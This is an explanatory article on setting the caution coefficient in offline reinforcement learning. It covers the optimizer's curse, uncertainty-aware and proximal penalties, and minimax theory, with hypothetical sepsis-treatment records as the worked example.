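# Risk aversion as a hyperparameter in offline reinforcement learning: how caution should depend on dataset quality and size

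## What is offline learning, and why does it call for caution?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make sequences of decisions by choosing actions, receiving numerical rewards, and adjusting its choices to collect more reward. Usually the program learns online, gathering its own data by acting. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed set of recorded decisions and tries nothing out during training. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain why this is useful in medicine, education and online recommendation, where people are part of the environment. Accurate simulators of people are hard to build, so an online learner would have to experiment on real people, and it would make its worst decisions early. Hospitals and companies already log their ordinary decisions, and an offline learner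 can train on those records.

The drawback is that a log contains only the results of decisions that somebody took. To do better than the people in the log, a program has to estimate the results of actions that appear there rarely or never. Caution, in the broad sense, is the degree to which the program avoids acting on such estimates. In most methods, the practitioner sets this degree with a number.

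### The basic terms, with an example

Hospital records of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, make a good running example. Physicians treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) divides each intensive-care stay into four-hour steps. The **state** is the patient's condition at the start of a step, recorded as 20 variables that include vital signs, laboratory results and the treatment so far. The **action** is one of 25 pairs of doses, which combine five levels of vasopressor with five of fluid. The **reward** is a number that scores the result. It is known only at the end of the stay, and only for the treatment the patient actually received. To keep the arithmetic simple, the reward in this example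 is 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not.

A **policy** is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. The **value** of an action is the total reward to expect from taking it now and following a given policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from state s with action a.

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, the value of a treatment under the reward just described is the patient's probability of survival.

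The **behaviour policy** is whatever rule produced the data. When the data come from many physicians, it is a blend of their choices. If six in ten give low fluids in some state and four in ten give high fluids, the behaviour policy in that state is 60% low and 40% high. The **dataset** is the recorded steps, each with its state, action, reward and next state. **Dataset quality** means how well patients fare under the behaviour policy, so one excellent physician in a mediocre department hardly raises it.

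**Coverage** is a separate property of the data that describes how well it represents the states a policy would reach and the actions it would take. Jiang and Xie measure it by dividing how often the policy would visit each state-action pair by how often that pair occurs in the data, then taking the largest ratio. If a new policy would give high-dose vasopressors to a certain kind of patient in 10% of its decisions, and such cases make up 0.1% of the records, the ratio is at least 100. If the records contain no such case, it is infinite. In one of their bounds, the error in estimating a policy's value grows with the square root of this ratio divided by the number of records, so a ratio of 100 rather than 1 cancels the benefit of a hundredfold increase in data. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, distinguishes covering every possible policy, which is very hard, from covering one good policy, which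 is much easier.

A dataset can have high quality but poor coverage, or the reverse. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) describes two extremes: expert datasets, produced by a near-optimal policy, and uniform datasets, in which all actions appear equally often. If every physician on a ward followed the same excellent protocol, their records would form an expert dataset with almost no information about alternatives. Assigning doses by lottery would produce a uniform dataset, but many patients would die.

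The simplest use of such records is **behaviour cloning**, which is supervised learning of the recorded actions. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats it as estimating the probability that a clinician picks each treatment given the patient's state. Because cloning ignores rewards, a clone of the 60/40 department reproduces the 60/40 split, whichever option saves more lives. Its small errors can also compound over a long stay. Learning from outcomes could improve on the recorded decisions, but it requires comparing estimated values, and that comparison errs in a predictable direction.

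### The optimizer's curse

Suppose ten treatments are equally good for a group of patients, 70% of whom survive under each, and the records cover 100 patients per treatment. A survival rate computed from 100 patients has a standard error (the typical size of its chance deviation from the truth) of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten tends to be too high. If every estimate is as likely to land below the truth as above it, all ten land below only once in 1,024 times.

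*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and calculated its size. When all the alternatives have the same true value and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest estimate exceeds that value on average by 0.56 standard errors for two alternatives, 0.85 for three, and 1.54 for ten. In the example, the excess is about 7 percentage points, so someone who adopts the winning treatment expects 77% survival and gets 70%. Quadrupling the number of records only halves the excess.

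| Patients per treatment | Standard error (points) | Expected excess of the largest of ten (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| 400 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 1,600 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The direction of the error does not depend on the bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. W is the treatment with the highest estimate, and B is the truly best treatment. W's estimate is at least as high as B's, and W's true value is at most B's. So the estimate minus the true value is at least as large for W as for B. Because the estimates are unbiased, this difference averages zero for B, and therefore zero or more for W.

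Expected disappointment is greatest when the treatments are equally good. It falls as their true values spread out, though more slowly than the original article reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error, raising the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard errors for three alternatives spaced one standard error apart. Disappointment is also smaller when the estimates share errors, such as a miscounted death rate for the whole ward, because these errors raise or lower all the estimates together.

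When all ten treatments are equally good, the curse makes the forecast inaccurate but causes no extra deaths, because the choice doesn't affect survival. The harm comes when some treatments have much less data than others. For example, a dataset might contain one standard treatment with a true survival rate of 70% and 1,000 recorded patients, and nine rare ones with a true rate of 50% and four patients each. A rare treatment looks better than the standard one if at least three of its four patients lived, which happens with probability 5/16. The chance that this happens for at least one of the nine is about 97%, so a program that picks the treatment with the highest estimated survival will nearly always choose a rare treatment over the better standard one.

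Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, extend the same example to 1,000 actions. One is excellent and has been tried 10,000 times, while the rest are nearly worthless and have been tried once each. Picking the action with the highest average then fails almost every time. They concede that the example may look contrived, but argue that choosing a policy is very similar because there are so many possible policies. With only ten distinct patient states and 25 actions, there are already about 95 trillion ways to assign one action to each state, and no archive could provide much evidence about most of them.

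Their analysis also explains why the standard remedy, pessimism, lowers the scores of treatments whose effects the data leaves uncertain. Underestimating one treatment does little harm as long as another good treatment is scored fairly, but a single large overestimate can determine which treatment is chosen.

### Why the errors persist offline

An online learner makes the same mistake but recovers from it. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes how the learner overrates an action, chooses it more often, collects the results and corrects the estimate. Overrating an action therefore does fairly little harm online. An offline learner cannot collect new results, so it keeps ranking the overrated treatment highest.

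An overestimate can also spread to other estimates. Many methods compute the value of one decision from the estimated value of the best action at the next, a procedure called bootstrapping. Each step takes a maximum over noisy estimates, so the optimizer's curse applies at every four-hour interval, and the overestimates carry back to earlier decisions in the stay. With neural networks, errors can also spread between actions, because raising the estimate for one action tends to raise the estimates for similar ones.

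*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment that separates the effect of lacking data from the effect of lacking interaction. Two identical networks learn to play Atari video games from the same stream of experience, but only one of them chooses the moves. The passive network generally failed to learn adequately, even though the same data was enough for the active one. After 100 million training steps, the two networks rated different actions best in more than 75% of situations, averaged over 57 games. The passive network strongly overestimated the value of some actions, increasingly so as training went on, but only in about 12 of the 57 games, so this growing overestimation probably doesn't fully explain the failure. Still, only the active network could test its estimates by trying the actions it rated best.

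The handicap can be severe enough to make learning counterproductive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which standard algorithms, trained only on a static dataset, did worse than the behaviour policy that had produced it, even when that policy was mediocre. A better algorithm cannot fill the gaps in the dataset. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an offline learner inherits its coverage from the behaviour policy instead of building it through exploration, as an online learner does.

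### Two kinds of uncertainty

**Aleatoric** uncertainty is randomness in the world itself, and no amount of data removes it. A physician who knows that the true survival rate is exactly 70% still cannot say whether the next patient will live. **Epistemic** uncertainty comes from lack of data, such as not knowing whether the rate is 70% or 60%. In the table above, the spread of individual outcomes is the same in every row, and only the standard error shrinks. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) points out that an online agent can reduce its epistemic uncertainty by interacting with its environment, whereas offline the reduction depends largely on the quantity and coverage of the data.

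A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models on the same records and measure how much they disagree, as *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) does. The optimizer's curse comes from this kind of uncertainty. Avoiding a treatment because its results vary widely from patient to patient reflects an attitude to risk instead, and a program may reasonably be very cautious about epistemic uncertainty but not about variation between patients, or the reverse.

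Some errors fit neither description well. *Medical world models* (2026) warns that clinical records are confounded by the way physicians select treatments. If physicians give vasopressors mostly to the patients who look sickest, judging partly by signs that nobody recorded, the drugs will look deadlier than they are. Adding a million more records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

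### What "more cautious" can mean

A simple cautious learner scores each action as follows and picks the highest score:

score = estimated value − α × uncertainty.

Here α is the **caution coefficient**, which the practitioner sets. The **realised caution** is α times the uncertainty, and it is the penalty applied to an action. Realised caution can change while α stays fixed. If the standard error is the measure of uncertainty and α is 2, the penalty is 9.2 points with 100 patients per treatment and 4.6 points with 400.

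People also call a policy cautious when it **stays close to the data**. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), for example, reports how often its policy agrees with the clinician's recorded choice. This closeness is an outcome of training, not a setting. A learner with no penalty will still stay close to the records if the physicians already chose the treatments with the highest estimated values. *SelfBC* (2024) separates the setting from the outcome by training one method with different weights on an imitation penalty and recording, for each weight, how far the final policy's actions lie from those in the dataset.

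So the claim that caution should fall may hold for the penalty but not for the coefficient. Notation adds to the confusion. In *Learning from Sparse Offline Datasets via Conservative Density Estimation* (2024) and *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a smaller value of the main parameter gives more conservative behaviour. *SHAPO* (2026), which concerns safe exploration online, uses a percentile α where smaller means more pessimistic. Under one of its schedules, α declines as samples accumulate, so caution rises, but a reader who took α for an ordinary caution coefficient would conclude the opposite. From here on, a larger caution coefficient always means more caution, whatever the original notation.

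### The claim

An intuitive rule for setting the coefficient is to reduce caution as the dataset grows and as the behaviour policy gets closer to expert.

The claim that caution should depend on dataset size is supported by the fact that standard errors shrink as the dataset grows, but this applies primarily to realised caution. Buckman and colleagues consider a coefficient that decays with dataset size and find it unconvincing. They argue that a principled decay would have to follow an estimate of uncertainty, and that anyone who has such an estimate may as well use it directly as the penalty.

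The half about expertise rests on a looser intuition, that good records call for less caution. However, the better the physicians, the more a policy can lose by departing from their practice. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* cites a supporting analysis of one-step decisions, in which choosing by a lower confidence bound (the estimate minus a margin for uncertainty) beats choosing by an upper one when a near-optimal policy produced the data. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) relays an observation that some datasets may reduce the need for pessimism, but those datasets are diverse and have good coverage. Records from expert physicians who all agree with one another lack that diversity, since they contain many good decisions but hardly any alternatives to compare them with.

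## How does a caution setting work, and can theory say what it should be?

Two papers address how large the caution coefficient should be for a single fixed dataset. Buckman and colleagues derive a guarantee that improves as the coefficient rises. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proves that cautious, neutral and optimistic rules all have nearly the same worst case. These results seem to disagree, but both hold, because the guarantees depend on different features of the data.

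In both papers, the measure of a choice is its **regret**, the value of the best option minus the value of the chosen one. If the best treatment saves 80% of patients and the program picks one that saves 70%, the regret is 10 percentage points.

### Splitting regret into two kinds of error

Buckman and colleagues begin with a result about any choice based on estimates. Let f(x) be the true value of option x and g(x) its estimated value. The truly best option is x*, and the program picks x̂, the option with the highest estimate. For any option x at all, the regret is the sum of three differences:

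f(x*) − f(x̂) = [f(x*) − g(x)] + [g(x) − g(x̂)] + [g(x̂) − f(x̂)].

The middle difference is never positive, because x̂ has the highest estimate, so removing it can only raise the total. The last difference is the overestimate of the chosen option, which cannot exceed the largest overestimate of any option. The first is the amount by which x falls short of the best option, plus the amount by which the program underestimates x. Since x can be any option, the tightest limit comes from the x that makes this sum smallest:

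regret ≤ min over x of {[f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − g(x)]} + max over x of [g(x) − f(x)].

This formalizes the earlier point that overestimates do more harm than underestimates, because the first part takes a minimum over the options and the second takes a maximum. The inequality cannot be tightened in general. If one option is worth 0, another is worth 1, and the program estimates both at 1, it can break the tie by choosing the option worth 0. Its regret is then 1, the most the inequality allows.

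In offline reinforcement learning, the options are policies. Let μ(π) be a limit on the error in the estimated value of policy π, valid for all policies at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Without any caution, the formula becomes

regret ≤ min over π of {shortfall(π) + μ(π)} + max over π of μ(π),

where the shortfall is how much worse π is than the best policy. A few expert demonstrations can make the first part small. The second part is small only if the data reveals the value of every policy, including trillions that nobody has ever followed.

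### A penalty for uncertainty

The first remedy Buckman and colleagues analyse is an **uncertainty-aware** penalty, which subtracts α times a bound on the error in the estimate at each decision. Each estimate builds on the estimates for later steps, so the penalties accumulate to α × μ(π), and a policy's score is its ordinary estimated value minus this total. α ranges from 0, which means no caution, to 1, which makes the score a lower confidence bound.

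Subtracting αμ(π) makes underestimates worse and overestimates milder. The largest possible underestimate grows from μ(π) to (1 + α)μ(π), while the largest possible overestimate shrinks to (1 − α)μ(π). The guarantee is then

regret ≤ min over π of {shortfall(π) + (1 + α)μ(π)} + (1 − α) × max over π of μ(π).

The penalty helps only because it differs between policies. Subtracting the same large number from every policy's estimated value, which the paper calls "blind pessimism", would also remove overestimates, but it would leave the ranking unchanged.

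For problems with a modest number of states, they compute the one-step limit from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average of bounded quantities can stray from its true mean. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is

u = 1/(1 − γ) × min{1, √(½ ln(2N/δ)) / √n},

where N is the number of state-action pairs and n is the number of records for the pair in question. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the largest total reward anyone could collect, so a pair with no records receives the largest penalty that could make sense.

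### Which coefficient gives the best guarantee?

After stating the guarantee, Buckman and colleagues remark that the best α generally lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Their formula does not support this. For a single comparison policy π, the right-hand side is

shortfall(π) + μ(π) + μ_max + α × [μ(π) − μ_max],

where μ_max is the largest uncertainty of any policy. The bracket multiplying α is never positive, so this is a straight line in α that slopes downward or stays flat. The full guarantee is the lowest of many such lines, so it cannot rise with α either. It is always at its best at α = 1, whatever the size or quality of the dataset. Other values can tie with 1 only when the policy that determines the bound is itself as uncertain as any other.

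Raising α above 1 does not help. The limit on overestimates, (1 − α)μ(π), then becomes negative and is largest for the most certain policy. The slope changes to μ(π) minus the smallest uncertainty of any policy. This difference is never negative, so the guarantee improves only until α reaches 1.

An example shows how this can differ from the best choice in practice. Suppose that doctors treat each patient once, and the records cover eleven treatments:

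- a standard treatment with a true survival rate of 70% and 1,000 patients
- a newer treatment with a true rate of 80% and 100 patients
- nine rare treatments with a true rate of 50% and four patients each.

With δ at 5%, Hoeffding's inequality gives margins of 5.5, 17.4 and 87.2 points respectively. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the two larger samples show exactly the true rates.

| α | Treatment chosen | Average regret (points) | Guaranteed limit on regret (points) |
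|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A rare one in 44% of datasets, otherwise the newer one | 13 | 103 |
| 0.5 | The newer one | 0 | 62 |
| 1 | The standard one | 10 | 21 |

With no caution, the program picks a rare treatment whenever all four of its patients survived. This happens for at least one of the nine rare treatments in 44% of datasets. At α = 1, the newer treatment scores 62.6 and the standard one 64.5, so the program picks the standard treatment even though the newer one is better. Any α between about 0.29 and 0.84 leads to the right choice. The guarantee is still tightest at α = 1, because it must also hold if the newer treatment's 100 patients were unusually lucky.

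With α fixed at 1, the practitioner still has to choose δ, the permitted chance of failure, but δ has a weak effect. In this example, lowering it from 5% to 0.1% widens every margin by only 28%.

### Where an intermediate optimum comes from

Part of the gap in the table comes from margins that are too wide. The newer treatment's margin is more than four times its standard error of 4 points, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any outcome between 0 and 1 and, here, for eleven treatments at once. Setting α to 0.5 partly corrects for this.

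The looseness can be severe in problems with many steps. Buckman and colleagues test their methods on a grid with 64 positions and four moves, or 256 state-action pairs, with γ = 0.99. If δ is 5%, their formula gives a pair with four records the same penalty as a pair with none. With 2,000 records spread evenly across the pairs, the penalty for a single step is still about 77% of the largest total reward possible.

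In the experiments, α absorbs all constants and is set to 1 after a small manual search. If those constants are the factor 1/(1 − γ) and the logarithmic term, this setting equals about 0.005 on the theorem's scale. The value that worked would then be a small fraction of the value with the best guarantee. Because both are written "α = 1", a practitioner could easily miss the difference.

The shape of the uncertainty estimate also affects performance. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets* (2022) studies one-step decisions in which the reward is a weighted sum of d features. The learner assumes the worst weights in a set of plausible ones, which can be a box, a ball or another shape, depending on how the learner measures distance. For the shapes indexed by p, the paper constructs problems where the learner loses at least an amount proportional to d^(1/p +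 1/2)/√n with probability at least one quarter. For a ball, where p = 2, that amount grows in proportion to d. The margin for a box grows only with the square root of the logarithm of d. Two validly pessimistic learners can therefore perform very differently, and comparing their coefficients would not explain why.

The other reason for an intermediate optimum is that a typical problem may be easier than the worst case. Buckman and colleagues argue that the two are usually close. They say that in most real tasks, bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the value of most policies is highly uncertain, so an overrated policy is likely to be bad. This is plausible when the alternatives are arbitrary combinations of actions, but less convincing when the rarely tried options are promising new drugs. If the nine rare treatments in the example saved 90% of patients instead of 50%, the program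 with no caution would almost always pick one of them and do better than any cautious program.

Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, argue against the penalty in a Bayesian setting. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over how good each action might be, and updates it with the data. They then look for a limit that regret stays below with high probability under the updated distribution. They conclude that penalising uncertainty can raise this limit even in very simple problems, because an uncertain action may also turn out to be much better than expected.

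Let D be a newer treatment's survival rate minus the standard treatment's, and suppose that, given the data, D follows a bell curve centred on a positive number. Choosing the standard treatment causes regret when D is positive, and choosing the newer one causes regret when D is negative. Because the curve is centred above zero, a regret of any given size is more likely under the standard treatment, however wide the curve is, so a penalty that switches the choice to the standard treatment can only do harm.

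This argument depends on the prior. With a sensible prior, the estimate for a treatment that saved four patients out of four is already far below 100%, which removes much of the optimizer's curse before any penalty is applied. Without one, the penalty has to make that correction. Petrik and colleagues also propose an alternative that directly minimises bounds on regret and can randomise between actions. On synthetic problems, it did better than a method based on lower confidence bounds.

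### A penalty for leaving the data

The second remedy in Buckman and colleagues is a **proximal** penalty, a form of behaviour regularisation. It requires no estimate of uncertainty. In each state, the program measures the total variation distance between its policy and the recorded behaviour, which is the share of probability that it would have to move to turn one into the other. In the department that splits 60/40 between low and high fluids, a policy of always giving low fluids is at a distance of 0.4. The program then subtracts

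α × distance / (1 − γ)².

The paper derives this penalty from the uncertainty-aware one by replacing the uncertainty of every action with its largest possible value. The penalty is then the same for moving toward a treatment with 10,000 records as for moving toward one with none. It concludes that uncertainty-aware methods are strictly better in principle, since any real information about uncertainty gives a tighter penalty.

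This derivation has two practical consequences. First, the penalty does not shrink as data accumulates, so the learner may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited records. Second, most of the nominal range of α is useless. Moving a share t of probability to a better action raises value by at most t/(1 − γ) but incurs a penalty of αt/(1 − γ)². Once α reaches 1 − γ, the penalty is at least as large as any possible gain, so the learner imitates the data. With γ = 0.99, this happens at α = 0.01.

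The advantage of the proximal penalty is that people can compute it. In 2020, the authors wrote that nobody knew how to calculate a valid uncertainty limit for a neural network, and they expected better estimates to make distance-based methods obsolete. Five years later that had not happened, and Jiang and Xie still describe behaviour regularisation as common practice. They also note that a popular shortcut for estimating uncertainty, which feeds the last layer of a neural network into a formula meant for linear models, breaks the theoretical guarantee.

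### What happened in the experiments

Buckman and colleagues compare four methods on the grid: imitation, a naïve method with no penalty, the uncertainty-aware penalty and the proximal penalty. Each move goes in a random direction with probability 0.2, and they average the results over 1,000 trials.

In one experiment, they fix the dataset at 2,000 transitions and vary the behaviour policy from random to optimal. In the other, the behaviour policy acts randomly half the time and optimally otherwise, and the dataset grows from a single transition to 200,000. The results broadly match their predictions:

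| Method | As the behaviour policy improves | As the dataset grows |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Improves | Stays limited by the behaviour policy |
| Naïve | Does poorly once the data has little variety | Approaches the best policy |
| Uncertainty-aware | Needs less data to do well | Approaches the best policy |
| Proximal | Follows imitation, at a somewhat higher level | Stops short of the best policy |

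The uncertainty-aware method did best overall. The authors also expect it to work on mixed records, such as a few expert demonstrations among many random ones. Imitation would copy the random actions too, while the uncertainty-aware learner could still follow the expert.

The proximal method improved on imitation even though it used α = 1, which by the theorem should have made the two identical. The absorbed constants again explain this. If the constant is 1/(1 − γ)², α = 1 in the experiments corresponds to 0.0001 in the theorem, a hundredth of the value at which the method becomes identical to imitation.

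The second set of experiments used neural networks on four MinAtar games, which are simplified versions of Atari video games. Each dataset had 500,000 transitions, and the behaviour policy ranged from near-optimal to random. Only the proximal penalty was practical here. The experiments used α = 0.25 and three trials per setting. The naïve method did well on random data and badly on near-optimal data, and imitation did the opposite. The proximal method generally matched imitation on near-optimal data and improved on it somewhat when the data was more varied.

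The exception was Freeway, where the proximal method barely improved on imitation, although the naïve method was near-optimal at intermediate levels of randomness. The penalty that helped in other games kept the proximal method from using good evidence here. Since the naïve method is the proximal method with α = 0, a smaller α would probably have helped on those Freeway datasets, while the near-optimal datasets still required a larger one.

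These experiments provide only limited evidence about the best α, because they compare methods and datasets at a fixed α rather than different levels of caution. The neural-network results also depended on when training stopped, since scores oscillated wildly between updates and many runs did well early and then collapsed. Avoiding divergence took about 250,000 training steps per update, whereas earlier work typically used fewer than 10,000. A coefficient that looks too low in such a system may be compensating for poor training.

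The authors do not recommend tuning α to solve the problem, because comparing values would require running each resulting policy in the environment, which offline learning does not allow. They nevertheless chose their own values by manual search, and for the games they tuned on only two datasets, both from Breakout, one near-optimal and one random. They also object to a coefficient that decays with dataset size, but that objection concerns the proximal penalty, which needs some such correction because it never shrinks by itself.

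### Why optimism can have the same worst case

Xiao and colleagues ask whether theory favours caution in the first place. They study the simplest case, a single decision among k actions, where action i has nᵢ records. Their rules pick the action with the highest value of

average recorded reward + α/√nᵢ.

In their notation, a negative α is cautious. If we write c for −α, the score is the average minus c/√nᵢ, and a larger c means more caution. A neutral rule has c = 0, and an optimistic rule has a negative c, which gives a bonus to actions with few records. The pessimistic rule sets c to √(2 ln(k/δ)), which makes the score a lower confidence bound. For ten actions and δ = 5%, c is about 3.3.

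They prove that every c between −√(2 ln(k/δ)) and +√(2 ln(k/δ)), for a suitable δ, is nearly **minimax optimal**, meaning that its regret on the worst possible problem is close to the lowest any method could achieve. This is because the action with the fewest records has only n_min of them, which leaves its true value uncertain by roughly 1/√n_min. A method incurs regret if it avoids this action when the action is the best one or chooses it when the action is bad, and no method can rule out both errors.

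The rules do no worse than this because their regret is at most the sum of the estimation errors for the best action and the chosen action, plus the adjustments the rule made to those two actions' scores. Each of these four terms is at most √(2 ln(k/δ)/n_min), whichever sign the adjustments have. The bound is therefore the same for caution and optimism, and it holds even if the rule is cautious about some actions and optimistic about others.

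The guarantee is weak. For ten treatments, with survival as the reward, it only drops below 100 percentage points, the largest possible regret, once every treatment has about 440 records. With 10,000 records for each treatment, it still allows a regret of about 25 percentage points. The guarantee shows that worst-case regret cannot determine which rule is better, but the choice of rule may still affect the results.

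It also fits the guarantee from Buckman and colleagues. At α = 1, their limit depends on the uncertainty of a good policy, whereas the minimax limit depends on the least-tried action. If the best action is the least-tried one and no other action is nearly as good, both limits are poor. If the best action has thousands of records, only the α = 1 limit is good.

The optimistic and pessimistic rules may no longer tie when the learner continues with online trials. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* proves that the optimistic rule, which chooses by an upper confidence bound, nearly achieves the lowest possible worst-case regret in that setting. The hard case for the pessimistic rule is again one where the best action has the fewest offline records, because a pessimistic learner has little reason to try that action.

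### Which data suits which rule

On particular problems, the three rules behave very differently. Xiao and colleagues derive a separate limit on regret for each rule, and the limits are small under different conditions:

| Rule | The regret limit is small if |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | at least one good action has many records |
| Optimistic | for some good action, every worse action has many records |
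| Neutral | some good action and every worse action have many records |

The pessimistic rule needs evidence for one good action, while the optimistic rule needs evidence against every bad action, because any bad action with few records might receive a large bonus. The neutral rule needs both kinds of evidence.

Pessimism works well when the data samples the best action often, and this condition is often easier to meet than the conditions for other rules. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes pessimism's success to this condition, under which the rule in effect relies on the preferences of whoever produced the data. Jiang and Xie show that if the confidence intervals are valid, the regret of the pessimistic choice is at most the best action's true value minus its lower confidence bound. This guarantee does not depend on uncertainty about the other actions.

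To estimate how often each condition holds, Xiao and colleagues suppose that m of the k actions, picked at random, have unlimited records and the rest have one record each. The limit for pessimism is then lower than the limit for optimism with probability at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. The subtracted term is the chance that the well-recorded actions are exactly the m worst. The probability is at least 50% when one of two actions is well recorded, 83% when two of four are, and 99.6% when five of ten are.

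Since this compares limits on regret rather than actual regret, the authors also ran simulations. They used 100 actions with average rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. The pessimistic rule had the lowest regret when 30% of the data came from the best action or from the tenth-best. The optimistic rule had the lowest regret when the best action supplied only one record in 10,000. With two actions, each of these two rules was best on about half of the problems. When a random half or quarter of the actions were well recorded, the share of problems on which pessimism was best quickly approached 100% as the number of actions grew.

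Real records are not random in this way, because physicians repeat treatments that seem to work. A well-recorded treatment is therefore more likely to be a good one, which favours pessimism further. Pessimism can be a disadvantage when every established treatment is poor and a better one has only just appeared. Both cases depend on where the records lie relative to the good actions, which the total number of records does not determine.

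### Is there a best rule for every problem?

Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can match the best reasonable method on every problem, even with two actions. A method is reasonable if its worst-case regret is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible. For any rule, there is a problem on which its regret is many times that of the best reasonable method, and the ratio grows without limit as data accumulates.

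The proof uses two mirror-image problems. The first action is better in the first problem, and the second action is better by the same amount in the second. A rule that leans toward one action makes very few mistakes on the problem where that action is better and more on the other. A rule that favors neither action does equally well on both problems, but on each it makes more mistakes than the rule that leans toward the better action.

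This result has limited practical importance because the theorem concerns ratios. In the pair of problems used in the proof, one action has an average reward of 1 and the other 0, and individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 records for each action, the neutral rule picks the wrong one with a probability below one in a trillion. A rule that leans modestly in the right direction fails about 200 times less often, but the difference is too small to notice. The theorem rules out a formal standard of optimality that works well for online learning, but it doesn't show that large avoidable losses are common.

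The paper then weights each problem by its difficulty, which does separate the rules. It defines difficulty as the error in estimating the best action's value when the best action is already known. The pessimistic rule's regret is at most this difficulty times a factor that grows very slowly with the number of records. For the neutral and optimistic rules, the ratio of regret to difficulty can become arbitrarily large.

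This result supports pessimism, but it depends heavily on the choice of weights. If the best action has hardly any records, its value is hard to estimate, and the criterion puts little weight on a learner's failure to find it. Pessimism fails on exactly these problems. The paper presents the result as a description of when pessimism is useful, which is when the data contains enough information to predict the value of the best action. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid overlooking a breakthrough would have no reason to adopt these weights.

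Jiang and Xie raise a different concern, which is that maximising worst-case return, as a pessimistic learner does, can lead to a different choice from minimising worst-case regret. Worst-case return is the reward the learner is sure to collect, while regret is how far its choice falls short of the best one available. Suppose a standard treatment saves between 60% and 65% of patients and a newer one between 40% and 95%. A pessimistic learner would choose the standard treatment because its worst case is better. But that choice could fall short by 35 points, if the newer treatment saves 95% and the standard one 60%, whereas choosing the newer treatment could fall short by at most 25. Giving the standard treatment to about 42% of patients at random, and the newer one to the rest, would reduce the largest possible average regret to about 15 points.

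They regard the choice between these goals as a design decision and recommend judging a method by the measure it was built to optimise. By that standard, the minimax tie is weaker evidence against pessimism, because it comes from scoring pessimistic rules on regret, which they were not built to optimise. They also describe a third goal, maximising the worst-case improvement over a reference policy. If the reference is current practice and the true environment is among those the learner considers, the resulting policy will never do worse than current practice.

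## How should caution change as the dataset grows?

An uncertainty-based penalty shrinks as relevant data accumulates, so the learned policy becomes less cautious even if the penalty's coefficient stays fixed. Whether the practitioner should also lower the coefficient depends on the type of penalty and on which part of the dataset has grown.

### An example with two treatments

Suppose doctors rate each patient's recovery from 0 to 1. Treatment A has 400 records with an average of 0.70, and treatment B has 4 records with an average of 0.85. A cautious program scores each treatment as its average minus c/√n, where n is its number of records and c sets the level of caution. A scores 0.70 − c/20 and B scores 0.85 − c/2, so the program chooses A if c is above 1/3. At c = 1, for example, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.35.

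If both treatments have 25 times as many records and the averages stay the same, each margin shrinks to a fifth of its former size, and A wins only if c is above 5/3. With c still at 1, the penalty on B drops from 0.50 to 0.10. A then scores 0.69 and B scores 0.75, so the program chooses B.

The result is different if only one treatment gains records:

| Records of A | Records of B | A wins if c is above | Choice at c = 1 |
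|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 0.33 | A |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.67 | B |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.31 | A |
| 400 | 100 | 3.00 | B |

The datasets in the second and third rows are almost the same size (10,100 and 10,004 records), but they lead to opposite choices. The dataset in the last row has only 500 records, yet it supports B more strongly than either of them. Extra records of A count slightly against B because they reduce the penalty on A. At c = 1, B needs more than 25 records to win when A has 400, and at least 45 when A has an unlimited number.

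In practice the averages would change too. B's average comes from four patients, and a treatment that stands out on so little data is probably overrated. If B's true average is 0.60, new records will lower the estimate and the program will keep choosing A. If it is 0.85, the penalty will shrink until the program switches to B. Any fixed c therefore eventually leads to the better treatment, as long as the department keeps adding records of both, for example by continuing to give B to 1% of its patients. If it dropped B after the first four, adding more records of A would not show which treatment is better.

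### Penalties that do not shrink

Behaviour regularisation does not relax in this way. With the proximal penalty from the previous section applied to this one-step decision, moving a share t of the patients from A to B raises the estimated average by 0.15t and adds a penalty of αt. The program therefore copies the department if α is above 0.15 and gives B to everyone if α is below 0.15.

This comparison does not depend on the number of records. With α = 0.2, the program still copies the department even after a million records have confirmed that B is better, while with α = 0.1 it gives B to everyone based on four patients. No single value suits both datasets, which is why the proximal method of Buckman and colleagues did not reach the best policy as their dataset grew.

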